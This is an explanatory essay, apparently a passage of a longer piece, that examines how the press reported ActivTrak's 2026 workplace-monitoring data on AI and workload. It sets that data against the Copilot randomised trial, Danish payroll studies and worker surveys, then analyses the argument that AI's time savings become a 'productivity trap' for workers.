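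In her Fortune article of 13 March, Burleigh quoted sentences from the report that are not in the release, including the one calling the data "unambiguous".

### Six articles compared

Williams, Small, Burleigh, Landymore, ForkLog and Newport all reported the increases in the use of email, chat and business software and a 9% fall in some measure of focus. They differed in what else they included.

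| Article | Sample given | Shorter workday and lower burnout risk | Expectation contrasted with the data | Wording on AI's effect | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, IT Brief | 163,638, and the subset of 10,584 | Both | Fewer jobs or fewer routine tasks | Adoption "has coincided with denser workdays" | None |
| Small, Entrepreneur | 164,000 | Neither | AI would handle busy work | AI is "revving up" work | None |
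| Burleigh, Fortune | 10,584 | Neither | Optional work, shorter weeks, more deep thinking | AI is "increasing strain for most employees" | Julie Bedard, on another study |
| Landymore, Futurism | 164,000 | Neither | Easier jobs | AI is "forcing employees to work harder" | Aruna Ranganathan, mainly on another study |
| ForkLog | 164,000 | Neither | Lighter workloads, shorter hours | AI "increased workload in nearly all areas" | None |
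| Newport, newsletter | 164,000 | Neither | More time for deep work and leisure | AI tools are "having this impact" | Aruna Ranganathan |

Leaving out a figure matters most when an article makes a claim about the same subject. Newport wrote mainly about concentration, so his readers lost little when he left out burnout risk. ForkLog, however, said the data refute the idea of shorter working hours, without mentioning that the average workday had shortened by nine minutes. Small, Burleigh and Landymore all raised the possibility of burnout without reporting that ActivTrak's measure of it had fallen.

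Neither outside expert was assessing ActivTrak's data in the remarks these articles quote. Bedard, of Boston Consulting Group, was describing her firm's research on mental fatigue. Ranganathan co-wrote the Berkeley study of a single technology company, according to Laura Counts of the university's business school. That study's findings resemble ActivTrak's, but they are separate evidence and cannot confirm that ActivTrak measured or compared its users correctly. Newport did comment favourably on ActivTrak's method.

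None of the six writers explained that ActivTrak sells employers software for monitoring staff, although Small called it a workforce analytics company. A reader commenting on Newport's article called it "weak" to rely on a report from a vendor with a message to support.

### 164,000 workers or 10,584

Landymore wrote that ActivTrak had examined the activity of more than 164,000 workers in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. ForkLog and The Donut's *AI is making work more intense, research shows* (2026) described the comparison the same way. But the before-and-after results come from 10,584 people, so these articles overstated the number about fifteenfold.

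Landymore and ForkLog could have spotted the mistake from their own articles. Both report that 80% of employees used AI, and Landymore mentions the "AI abstainers" whose focus time did not change. People who have never used AI cannot be compared before and after they started using it, so at most about 131,000 of the employees could have been in such a comparison.

ForkLog also tied the comparison to all 443 million hours of activity. If each of the 10,584 people worked 240 days in the two periods together, at seven hours a day on a computer, they logged:

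10,584 × 240 × 7 ≈ 17.8 million hours

That is about 4% of the total.

The actual sample of ten thousand is large enough to estimate an average precisely, but the larger number in news reports makes the results look more general than they are. A reader would assume that email time had doubled for nearly everyone ActivTrak monitors, when it had doubled for a group that the company selected without explaining how.

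ActivTrak's release made the mistake easy. It opens with the 163,638 employees and the 443 million hours, then summarizes the before-and-after results without giving the number of people they cover. That number, 10,584, appears only at the very end, after the company description, in a footnote that Williams evidently read.

### What happened to the shorter workday

As evidence that AI had not shortened working hours, ForkLog reported that AI users work eight minutes longer than colleagues who don't use it. ForkLog presented this figure as a result of the new study, but it does not appear in the March release. It matches the figure in the 2025 edition of ActivTrak's report.

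Even if the figure had been current, it would not have ruled out shorter hours, because AI users can work longer than other people while both groups work less than before. Suppose AI users' days were eight minutes longer than other people's in both 2023 and 2025. The growth in the share of users from 53% to 80% would by itself have raised the average workday by about two minutes (8 × 0.27). The average actually fell by nine minutes, so each group's workday would have had to shrink by about eleven.

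Two years earlier, Catacora (2024) reported on the 2024 edition of ActivTrak's study for the site Allwork.Space, in *Workers Overwhelmed, Disengaged Even As AI Use Shortens Workday*. He wrote that gains in efficiency had shortened the average workday by 15%. In 2026 the workday was again slightly shorter and AI use was much more common, but most articles left out the workday and said that AI was adding to people's work. None of the nine news headlines on a later version of ActivTrak's coverage list, from outlets including Forbes, Inc. and Bloomberg, mentions the shorter workday. An average for all employees cannot show that AI shortened the workday in either year.

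By August, Fortune (2026) was citing the 443 million hours under the heading "The Research Is Consistent". The article said that workers were getting more work "with the same number of hours in the day". Every day has the same number of hours, but readers would probably take the phrase to mean that working time had not changed. ActivTrak had already published a less consistent picture in July, when Altemus wrote that the heaviest AI users showed the opposite of a treadmill of overwork.

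A second round of articles followed ActivTrak's 29 October release about AI users' longer workdays. In Futurism, *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) described a "survey" in which heavy AI users spent as much as 90 minutes more at work. The result came from computer logs, not a survey, and heavy users probably had the smallest gap, not the largest. "End up" in the title also suggests that employees' days grew longer after they started using AI, but the study compared them with other people.

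PCWPlus reported the same study more precisely. It gave the averages for both groups and explained that the difference reached an hour and a half only in the most extreme case. But the line under its headline says AI lengthens workdays.

### How burnout and strain entered the story

Small wrote that "the findings suggest" AI could lead to "cognitive overload, burnout, and declining work quality over time". The release contains no such suggestion. The words almost certainly come from Ranganathan, who, according to Landymore, told the Journal that doing more work with AI "can lead to cognitive overload, burnout, poorer decision-making and declining work quality". Small lists three of her four dangers in the same order and, like her, first acknowledges that AI may raise productivity in the short term.

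Small left out the researcher's name, which made her warning look like a result of ActivTrak's study. The warning may be right, and he kept the word "could", but readers could not tell that it drew on research at a different company, or that ActivTrak's own burnout measure had moved in the opposite direction.

Burleigh went further in her own voice, writing that AI was increasing strain for most employees. ActivTrak's closest measure of strain is burnout risk, which is based on hours, and it fell. Her evidence for strain comes from the Berkeley and Boston Consulting Group studies she describes later in the article, and it does not cover "most employees" either.

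Her description of the before-and-after results also goes beyond what the software can record. She wrote that time had risen across "every job responsibility" and that people were spending longer on "grunt work like emails". ActivTrak measured how long people spent in each type of software. If Ruth, the hypothetical claims handler, spends an hour writing to a family about why their claim has failed, the software records an hour of email, although it may be the most important work she does that day.

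### Numbers that changed on the way

Some errors made the results look smaller. The Donut reported that time spent on email, messaging and chat had "nearly doubled", but the increases were 104%, which is slightly more than double, and 145%, which is almost two and a half times the original amount.

Fortune seems to have changed its headline. A copy of Burleigh's article dated 13 March, *AI isn’t reducing workloads for employees, it’s straining them* (2026), says in its headline that "deep-focus work has fallen by 9%", while the headline on Fortune's own site says that "focused work sessions fell by 9%". The first wording fits the drop in AI users' daily focus time, which Burleigh does not mention. The second fits the figure in her article, the length of an average session among all employees, but could easily be read as meaning that people had fewer sessions, when they had slightly more.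 Burleigh also wrote that focused hours fell by an "additional 2%", as if the two percentages could be added together, but the 2% fall in total focus time already includes the effect of shorter sessions.

Newport described the findings differently in two newsletters. In the first, he quoted the Journal's statement that use of business-management tools had risen by 94%. In the second, *Avoiding Digital Productivity Traps*, he wrote that AI had increased "administrative tasks by more than 90%". But time in these tools is not always administrative, since accountants use accounting software for their main work. Newport also described all 164,000 people as knowledge workers, although ActivTrak's sample includes construction companies and schools. He wrote that many of them were overwhelmed, although nobody had asked them whether they were.

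ForkLog reported that the annual audience of ChatGPT's website had grown by 145%. ActivTrak reported the same percentage increase for chat and messaging, which ForkLog did not give separately. The match may be a coincidence, or ForkLog may have confused chatbots with chat.

Even Williams, the most careful of the six, made one of ActivTrak's vaguer claims more misleading. The company's release said weekend work had increased by more than 40%, and she added "overall", but the figures are averages covering only the people who worked on a given Saturday or Sunday.

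### Were the headlines fair to the release?

The Journal's headline, "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense", was fair to what ActivTrak had announced. ActivTrak wrote in the release that AI was increasing "the speed, density and complexity of work rather than reducing it". It continued, "Despite expectations that AI would reduce workloads, the findings show otherwise."

The company also supplied the causal language. It wrote that AI was "amplifying work activity", and Mauch said in the release that AI "isn't reducing work". Some outlets were more cautious. The Donut wrote that AI "may be doing the opposite" of easing the workday, and Benzinga wrote that it "may be increasing workloads". Williams's phrase "has coincided with" describes the findings better than anything in the release, because they came from a before-and-after comparison without a comparison group.

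The contrast with earlier hopes came from ActivTrak itself. Besides the line about expectations in the release, the report describes a "prevailing assumption" that AI makes the workday lighter and shorter, and Altemus wrote on ActivTrak's blog that employees had thought AI would replace a large part of their work. Burleigh added the link between this assumption and Musk, Hassabis and Yuan. This made the story livelier, but it meant the data were now supposed to disprove forecasts about the next decade or two rather than a belief about the present.

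In *New research suggests that AI is making people work harder than ever*, the entertainment site Supercar Blondie recalled Bill Gates's suggestion of a two-day working week within ten years and wrote that ActivTrak's research "appears to throw that theory on its head". ActivTrak's records end in 2025, so they cannot refute a forecast for about 2035.

The release is a weaker excuse for the omissions. ActivTrak put the shorter workday in its opening paragraph, in the same sentence as the claim about speed and density, and listed the fall in burnout risk among its key findings. A short news item cannot include every number, and a nine-minute change is minor news. But a writer who warns readers about burnout should tell them that the study found a fall in what it called burnout risk.

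Even without access to ActivTrak's records, reporters could also have questioned the release by asking how many minutes the 145% increase in chat amounted to, or what had happened to people who did not adopt AI. In the six articles, no reporter asks either question about email or chat.

### Who wrote of a "productivity trap"

The software vendor Allo used the phrase "productivity trap" in a blog post about ActivTrak's data, *The AI Productivity Trap*, and Newport used a similar one, "Digital Productivity Traps". Williams, Small, Burleigh, Landymore and ForkLog did not use the phrase. OMR's *Why AI is Increasing Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) called the Berkeley study's findings a "high-speed trap", and Landymore, also writing about that study, described a "vicious cycle".

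| Writer | Expression | Study it describes | What happens in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport | "Digital Productivity Traps" | ActivTrak | Tools speed up the wrong tasks, and people accomplish less over time |
| Allo | "The AI Productivity Trap" | ActivTrak | Teams produce more, but results barely improve |
| OMR | "High-speed trap" | Berkeley | People work faster, take on more and extend their hours |
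| Landymore | "Vicious cycle" | Berkeley | Faster work raises expectations, which make people rely on AI more |

The writers disagree about output. Newport thinks people in the trap accomplish less, and suggests they judge a tool by the results that matter in their job, such as a professor's published papers or a manager's completed projects. Allo says teams produce more but gain little from it. ActivTrak's data cannot settle this because they don't include a measure of output. Allo does mention that the before-and-after results come from 10,584 people.

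The idea that saved time fills up with more work came from ActivTrak's Mauch, not from the company's report. She told the Journal that AI does create efficiency, but that "the capacity it frees up immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". According to the report, there is no evidence yet that AI frees capacity. ForkLog printed her comment and the report's conclusion in the same article without noting the difference.

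Both could be true if AI saves Ruth ten minutes on a letter and she starts on the next claim straight away. Her log would then show unbroken work, so Mauch could not use it as evidence that AI had saved the ten minutes. Someone would have to time the letter with and without AI to know that.

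## How much working time AI saves and where the time goes

Timing Ruth's letter with and without AI would show the time saved on one task. Surveys usually ask for something broader, the time that workers think AI saves them in a week. Neither figure is the number of hours people work, and both can rise while hours stay the same. Suppose Ruth writes five letters a day, and an AI assistant cuts each one from 15 minutes to 9:

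| Part of Ruth's day | Before | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 15 min | 9 min | −6 min |
| All five letters | 75 min | 45 min | −30 min |
| Correcting a colleague's AI-written drafts | None | 10 min | +10 min |
| Claim files | 3 h | 3 h 20 min | +20 min |
| Workday | 9 h | 9 h | None |

Ruth could truthfully tell a pollster that AI saves her two and a half hours a week. She still logs off at 5:10 p.m.

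### A randomised trial of an office assistant

In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into its programs for email, meetings and documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports the results for 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. The firms distributed some of their scarce licences by lottery, and the researchers used Microsoft's activity logs to compare winners with losers for up to 24 weeks. Because the licences were assigned by chance, a promotion or a merger was as likely to affect one group as the other, whereas such events could distort ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison.

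| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Effect of getting a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11 h 39 min | −1 h 17 min | −3 h 34 min |
| Email outside usual hours | 2 h 11 min | −18 min | −50 min |
| Stretches of 30 minutes or more without email | 26 h 11 min | +1 h 26 min | +3 h 58 min |
| Scheduled meetings in Teams | 5 h 13 min | No clear change | No clear change |
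| Time in Word | 1 h 38 min | No clear change | No clear change |

People with a licence replied to about as many email conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they handled roughly the same correspondence in less time. They did not complete noticeably more documents, but they finished those written with colleagues about 42 hours sooner, out of an average of 12 days. Both figures are elapsed time, including nights and weekends.

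People used Copilot most in meetings, yet they spent no less time in them. The researchers suggest that workers can reorganise their own inboxes but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and most of those colleagues had no Copilot licence. Meetings may also have become more useful, so people moved more work into them.

The estimate that regular users saved 3 hours 34 minutes assumes that they account for the whole effect of the licences. Dividing 1.29 hours by 3.56 implies that regular users were about 36% of licence holders. If occasional users also saved time, the estimate is too high. The paper's estimate for everyone who used the assistant at all, 80% of licence holders, is two hours a week in the second half of the trial.

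The result also depends on what counts as email time. The researchers treated an email session as continuing until someone had gone 15 minutes without opening a message. If Ruth read one email at 10:00 and another at 10:12, and worked on a claim in between, all twelve minutes would count. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, which reported on the same trial when it covered 56 firms, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) counted only time spent reading messages. On that measure, a licence saved 12 minutes a week instead of 77. Much of the larger saving may therefore come from checking email in fewer, more compact sessions.

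Even the smaller figure is a decrease, whereas ActivTrak reported that email time rose by 104% after people adopted AI. A rise that large would have added twelve hours of email a week for the workers in Microsoft's trial. The two studies covered different people and measured email time differently, but a difference in measurement seems unlikely to turn a modest saving into a doubling. The trial is much better evidence on whether an AI assistant increases the time a person spends on email.

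AI could still increase email if everyone used it to write more messages. The researchers compared workers who had many licensed colleagues with those who had few, and both groups saved about the same amount of time on email. But even in the first group, an average of only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had a licence, so the trial cannot show what happens when a whole office uses AI.

The trial also can't show whether people worked fewer hours, because Microsoft's logs cover only its own programs. People spent 18 fewer minutes on email outside their usual hours, which may have given them more free time in the evenings. The other 59 minutes saved could have gone to work the logs don't cover, such as claim files, or to breaks. Microsoft sells Copilot and its researchers ran the trial, so it had a reason to look for savings, but it also published the unflattering result for meetings.

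### Recorded hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for the effects of AI chatbots in official records of hours and pay. Their main source was a survey in late 2024 of about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers, who included accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks, came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful. The researchers linked the survey answers to monthly records up to December 2024 and compared how hours and pay had changed among chatbot users and non-users since the release of ChatGPT two years earlier.

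They found no effect on either, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2%, which is 44 minutes of Denmark's usual 37-hour full-time week. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains.

An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models* (2025), reported an average time saving of 3%, or about 67 minutes of a 37-hour week. If users had taken all of that time off paid work, the records should have shown a fall in paid hours.

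Most chatbot users (85%) said they put the time they saved into other tasks. About 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure; people could evidently give more than one answer. Some of the other work existed only because of AI. Checking quality and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of chatbots, largely from monitoring how their students used AI.

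The Danish records could miss a salaried accountant who starts leaving at four on Fridays, or one who begins answering messages at night, because payroll data generally show the hours an employer pays for. Comparing users with non-users also cannot detect a change that affects both groups equally.

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh estimate from a representative survey of Korean workers that AI reduces working time by 3.8%. Workers who saved more time did not report producing more. The researchers conclude that people spend the saved time mainly on leisure at work, which employers' records would still count as working time.

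In ActivTrak's logs, the part of the day outside work applications shrank by 28 minutes between 2023 and 2025. Leisure on the job, which would appear as longer breaks or more time on non-work sites, therefore does not seem to have grown at the company's customers. However, people whose employers monitor their screens have a reason to avoid it.

### Longer hours in American time diaries

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in an American study, *AI and the Extended Workday*. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did the previous day. Their sample of 124,385 respondents from 2004 to 2023 excludes the technology sector. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with the text of AI patents.

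After the release of ChatGPT, working time in occupations more exposed to AI rose relative to less exposed ones. The relative increase was 3.75 hours a week for an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure compared with one at the 25th. People in exposed occupations also had less leisure time, especially away from screens. The effect was stronger in regions where people searched for AI more often on Google, which supports the idea that AI contributed to it.

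Exposure is not use, however, and the data cover only about thirteen months after ChatGPT appeared. Suppose that 30% of workers in a highly exposed occupation used AI in 2023, and nobody in a less exposed one did. If only the users worked longer, each would have had to add:

3.75 / 0.30 = 12.5 hours a week

That is implausible for such an early period. AI could also have lengthened the hours of people who did not use it, for instance by raising customers' expectations, but so could anything else that made office workers busier than other workers in 2023. The survey has different respondents each year, so the researchers could not check whether anyone worked longer hours after starting to use AI.

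In contrast, Dominski and Lee (2025) linked a different measure of exposure to the American Current Population Survey and found that greater exposure was associated with shorter hours and lower employment, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025). The Danish study is more informative than either American study about people who use AI, because it identifies them and follows the same workers over time.

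Jiang and colleagues also found that when the pandemic moved office work into homes in 2020, hours rose more in remote-capable occupations that were more exposed to AI monitoring technology. Everyone in ActivTrak's sample works under monitoring software. If monitoring encourages longer hours, they may be less likely than other workers to turn saved time into a shorter day.

### What workers report

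Surveys cover more kinds of work than Microsoft's logs and more recent tools than the Danish records. The largest recent one is Northeastern University's AI & Society Survey. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers 20,275 American workers gave between June and August 2026.

Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly, while 33% used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. If their estimates are right, each of them saves enough time for a four-day week.

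The published shares give a minimum for the average. If the 9% saved exactly eight hours each and the remaining 24% saved exactly one, the saving per worker would be:

0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.96 hours, or about 58 minutes a week

The national average of roughly an hour saved per week describes few individual workers. Among workers in information and technology, 74% saved at least an hour, compared with 20% in hospitality and service. The share was 59% among people with a graduate degree and 20% among high school graduates.

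OpenAI's figure is much higher. In December 2025, it reported that employees at companies with ChatGPT enterprise accounts saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours over a five-day week. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day*, took the figure from a Goldman Sachs report and calculated that a team of 50 would recover 33 to 50 hours every day. OpenAI sells these accounts, and the companies that buy them probably have more work suited to a chatbot than most companies do. Lichtenberg's calculation assumes that everyone on the team saves the average amount and that nobody else spends time correcting the results.

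OpenAI also found that 75% of these employees could now complete tasks they previously could not do. Time savings are hard to define for such tasks. Suppose Ruth receives a medical report in Portuguese. Without AI she would have sent it to a translator, but with a chatbot she reads it in ten minutes. If she estimates that translating it herself would have taken five hours, she can report saving almost five hours, even though reading it added ten minutes to her workday.

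In March 2026, the US Census Bureau asked workers how much extra time they would have needed without AI. Of those who had used AI at work in the previous week, 15% said more than four hours. In the Northeastern survey a few months later, 9% of workers, or a fifth of the 45% who used AI at least monthly, reported saving at least eight hours. AI improved between the two surveys, but the gap probably also reflects differences in the questions and the samples. Northeastern recruited people online without random selection, then weighted the answers to match the population.

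In an October 2026 survey of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs, 76% of the AI users who saved time estimated that they saved an hour or more in a typical week. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid the polling company Pollfish to run the survey. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* gives the results.

When the pollsters asked what people did with the time, 39% said they finished work earlier and 26% said they took on additional tasks. Finishing work earlier could mean starting the next task sooner or stopping for the day sooner. Even if respondents meant the former, the poll only weakly supports the idea that workers immediately refill all the time they save.

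In Hubstaff's poll, 46% of AI users said that their employers expected them to handle more after they began using AI, and only 5% reported a lighter workload. Lazer and colleagues found that the share reporting higher expectations was 66% where almost everyone at work used AI and 25% where only a few people did. AI may not have caused this difference, because busy, ambitious companies may adopt it more widely.

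Some of the savings create work for other people. In Hubstaff's poll, 45% of AI users said they spent at least an hour a week reviewing or fixing colleagues' AI output. If someone saves twenty minutes by sending a colleague a careless AI draft, and the colleague spends ten minutes correcting it, the team saves only ten minutes, but a survey of each person's own savings would count twenty.

Converted to a common unit, the estimates of time saved range from 12 minutes to 5 hours a week:

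| Estimate | Kind of evidence | When people used the tools | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot licence, reading email only | Randomised trial with logs | 2023–24 | 12 min |
| Copilot licence, email sessions | Randomised trial with logs | 2023–24 | 1 h 17 min |
| Danish chatbot users, 3% of 37 hours | Workers' estimates | 2023–24 | About 1 h 7 min |
| All American workers, minimum average | Workers' estimates | Mid-2026 | 58 min |
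| ChatGPT enterprise users | OpenAI's figure | Late 2025 | 3 h 20 min to 5 h |

The trial is the strongest evidence on whether AI caused a saving, but it can't show the total across all of a person's tasks. Workers can estimate that total, and only they can say what they meant to do with the time. Their estimates are less reliable because they have to imagine how long a week's work would have taken without AI. The Danish records are the best evidence on hours actually worked, and they show no change large enough to matter to most people's schedules.

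### Shorter days for bosses

The most favourable evidence for shorter days comes from managers. In April 2026, the software company monday.com paid Nielsen to survey 1,701 directors and senior managers in seven countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) reports that 43% of those in Britain said AI had shortened their working day, as did 40% in the United States, 38% in Australia and 29% in France. The survey relied on the managers' own accounts, not records of their hours, and only 350 of them were British.

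*AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 60% of the same British managers spent less time on administrative tasks such as status updates and emails. But 44% spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, and 55% said that finding and testing worthwhile uses of AI took more effort than it saved. Unless none of that 55% also reported a shorter day, some managers gave answers that are difficult to reconcile.

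Employees may disagree. The 2 December headline of Cawley's (2026) *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* adds that most normal workers don't agree. The Nielsen survey polled only directors and senior managers, so it cannot show whether other workers disagree.

A difference between directors and their staff would be plausible, though, because Lazer and colleagues found that time savings rise steeply with seniority, and directors also have more control over their schedules. If AI saves Ruth's director an hour, he can leave at four, and he may have saved some of that hour by having Ruth do the checking. Ruth can't leave early if AI saves her an hour, because she has fixed hours and a productive-time goal.

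### From chatbots to AI agents

The Copilot trial and the Danish and American studies of hours all use data that end in 2024 or earlier, when workplace AI mostly summarised, drafted and answered questions. The older estimates of time saved per task are therefore out of date, and probably too low for work that suits AI agents, which can carry out a sequence of tasks.

The finding that hours did not change may not last either. A saving of 3% across Ruth's team of nine adds up to about a quarter of one person's job, which is too little for her employer to cut a post and easy for the team to absorb. If agents saved a third of the team's time, as in the earlier example of the claim files, the employer would have to find much more work, shorten the working week or employ fewer people. Payroll records would show a shorter week or a smaller staff. But recorded hours did not change even among Danish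 workers who reported large gains.

AI agents will also need supervision, and the time this takes will reduce the net saving. In the April survey, 55% of British senior managers expected to manage more AI agents than people within a year. But 60% of British respondents said their typical AI pilot was still in progress, so their reports of shorter days mostly predate managing agents on that scale.

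Some logs cover 2026, including those in ActivTrak's October study, in which AI users had longer workdays than non-users. Wilkins suggests this may mean employers are using AI as an excuse to demand more work, however much time it saves, but comparing users with non-users cannot test that.

AI agents make computer logs a less reliable measure of work. If an agent drafts twenty claim decisions on a remote server while Ruth is in a conference room, ActivTrak's software records no activity on her computer. If she then spends an hour checking the drafts, the software records an hour in the claims system, just as it would if she had spent that hour on a single file.

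## The argument that rising productivity is a trap

Articles about a productivity trap seldom set out the argument in full. It has five premises:

1. AI speeds up tasks.
2. People refill the freed time with work.
3. Their workload or work intensity therefore rises.
4. The extra work strains them.
5. They cannot easily opt out.

If all five are true, a tool that saves people time can leave them worse off. But any of them could be false. Ruth would not be trapped if she settled more claims and enjoyed it, or if she disliked the extra work but could refuse it.

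### Faster tasks

Measured time savings support the first premise, though they range from minutes to hours a week. The main objection is that checking an AI's work can take longer than doing the work. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 121 software professionals about times when AI had made their jobs harder. Respondents described extra work or greater demands in 59 of the answers. One said reviewing faulty AI code "took longer than writing the feature from scratch".

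The researchers asked specifically for bad experiences, so the 59 answers do not show how common the problem is. Broader evidence suggests it is the exception. In their Korean survey, Suh and Oh found that AI users saved time on 140 of 156 work tasks and lost time on ten, including some that involved customer complaints. Someone who mostly handles complaints may have no saved time to fill with more work.

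### Where the freed time goes

Small quotes Gabriela Mauch as telling the Wall Street Journal that the capacity AI frees "immediately gets repurposed", which sums up the second premise. On this account, people start the next task as soon as they finish the last one. It is unclear from her comment whether they choose that task themselves or managers assign it, and ActivTrak's logs cannot confirm her interpretation.

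Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan observed refilling directly in their Berkeley study of a 200-person technology company, which they describe in the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. From April to December 2025, they observed work in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Ye told Laura Counts that the researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work. She asked employees what they now attempted that they would not have tried before, and how they felt at the end of the day.

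People's jobs had widened. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. This created more work for the engineers, who had to review AI-assisted code, finish colleagues' incomplete pull requests and coach people who were "vibe-coding", or describing a program in words and letting AI write it. Many of the requests for help came informally, in a chat thread or at someone's desk.

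Employees also worked during their breaks. They wrote prompts at lunch, in meetings or while waiting for a file to load, and some sent a last prompt before leaving their desks so that the AI could keep working while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot felt more like chatting than working, which made it easy to do in the evening or early morning. Some employees realised only later that their breaks no longer felt restful.

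The pace increased too, as people kept several tasks going at once. An engineer might write code by hand while AI generated another version, or run several agents in parallel. Employees felt they had a partner in AI, but had to keep switching their attention and checking its output.

Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which faster work raised expectations of speed, so people relied on AI more, attempted more kinds of work and ended up with more to do. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more." Their account goes further than Mauch's explanation, because employees who gave up their breaks and evenings were adding more work than AI had saved them.

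The study is much better at showing how refilling happens than how often. The findings may not apply to companies with a fixed amount of work, such as insurers. The researchers had no comparison group and relied partly on employees' memories of how they worked before AI. Their article gives no figures for hours or tasks, so the size of the increase is unknown. They describe the research as still in progress.

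The Korean survey is the best evidence against the claim that time saved with AI fills up with more work. Suh and Oh questioned 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Among those who used AI, time saved had practically no correlation with change in output (0.008). The share of their time at work spent on leisure grew by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The researchers suggest that salaried workers with fixed quotas have little reason to produce more.

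A defender of the trap argument can reply that workers' estimates of their own output are unreliable. In the same survey, 36% of users said their output had fallen since they began using AI, which is surprising for a tool that saves time on most tasks. Random errors in such estimates would push the correlation towards zero, but they would not explain the extra leisure. The Korean and Berkeley findings may both be right if people with fixed quotas take longer breaks while people with endless lists of projects start the next one.

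### Newport's comparison with email

Newport fears that AI will repeat the pattern of office computers, email, mobile devices and video calls. Each was supposed to speed up the tedious parts of jobs and leave people more time for deep work and leisure. He writes that people instead became busier without producing more of the work that matters most.

Newport's most detailed example is email. It took less effort than a fax or voicemail, so workers began sending messages back and forth all day. He thinks people may now be doing the same with small tasks, trading ideas with chatbots and generating memos and slides that are often too sloppy to use.

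The comparison applies best to documents that other people have to read. An email written in one minute can take ten recipients a minute each to read, and an AI-written memo can take up colleagues' time in the same way. A private question to a chatbot does not burden colleagues in this way. Newport gives no measurements for the earlier technologies. In Microsoft's randomised trial, workers spent less time on email when they had an AI assistant.

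Email is also an example of what economists call the *rebound effect*. When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the expected saving. In 1865, the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal.

The same can happen with working time. In the earlier example, AI saved Ruth 30 minutes a day on five letters. If she writes more of them, the saving shrinks or disappears:

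| Letters per day with AI | Time on letters | Time saved | Rebound: share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 min | 30 min | 0% |
| 8 | 72 min | 3 min | 90% |
| 10 | 90 min | −15 min | 150% |

Economists also call it an *indirect* rebound when people use what they save for something else, as Ruth would if she spent the 30 minutes on claim files. The second premise of the trap argument therefore describes a rebound in working time. A rebound need not hurt anyone, and Ruth might be pleased to write ten letters if claimants get clearer answers. In the trap argument, however, the extra work also strains her and she can't easily stop.

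The *productivity paradox* is a different puzzle, in which a technology spreads but measured productivity does not rise. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, March 2026) reported similar findings for AI. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but did find gains in customer service and software development. In a survey of 6,000 executives, 90% saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their companies over the previous three years.

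By late April, Fortune (2026) was describing productivity gains as visible in the data, and Morgan Stanley's economists pointed to rising output with stable employment. Gallup found that many workers still saw the benefits in individual tasks more than in how their workplace ran.

The trap argument can conflict with the productivity paradox. In the usual version of the trap, people produce more and suffer for it, so output should rise. Newport's version, in which people are busier but achieve little more, fits the paradox better. Suh and Oh explain the paradox without a trap. If workers take the gains as leisure on the job, they benefit in a way that productivity statistics don't measure.

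### More tasks, or harder ones

If Ruth saves an hour on letters and spends it on another claim, her workload grows. But her day becomes more intense only if the claim is more demanding than the letters or she skips a break to finish it.

There is some evidence that the replacement work is harder. Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work*, published in June 2026, surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 markets. Two-thirds said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work. Just over half said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output. While 41% said they had more decisions to make, 35% disagreed. A claims handler who used to recover from difficult files by writing routine letters could find her day more tiring once AI writes them, even if she settles no more claims.

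A survey of public employees gives a reason to doubt that workloads generally rise. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Among those who used generative AI, 79% said it made them more productive, but only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. At least half of users therefore felt more productive without reporting higher expectations.

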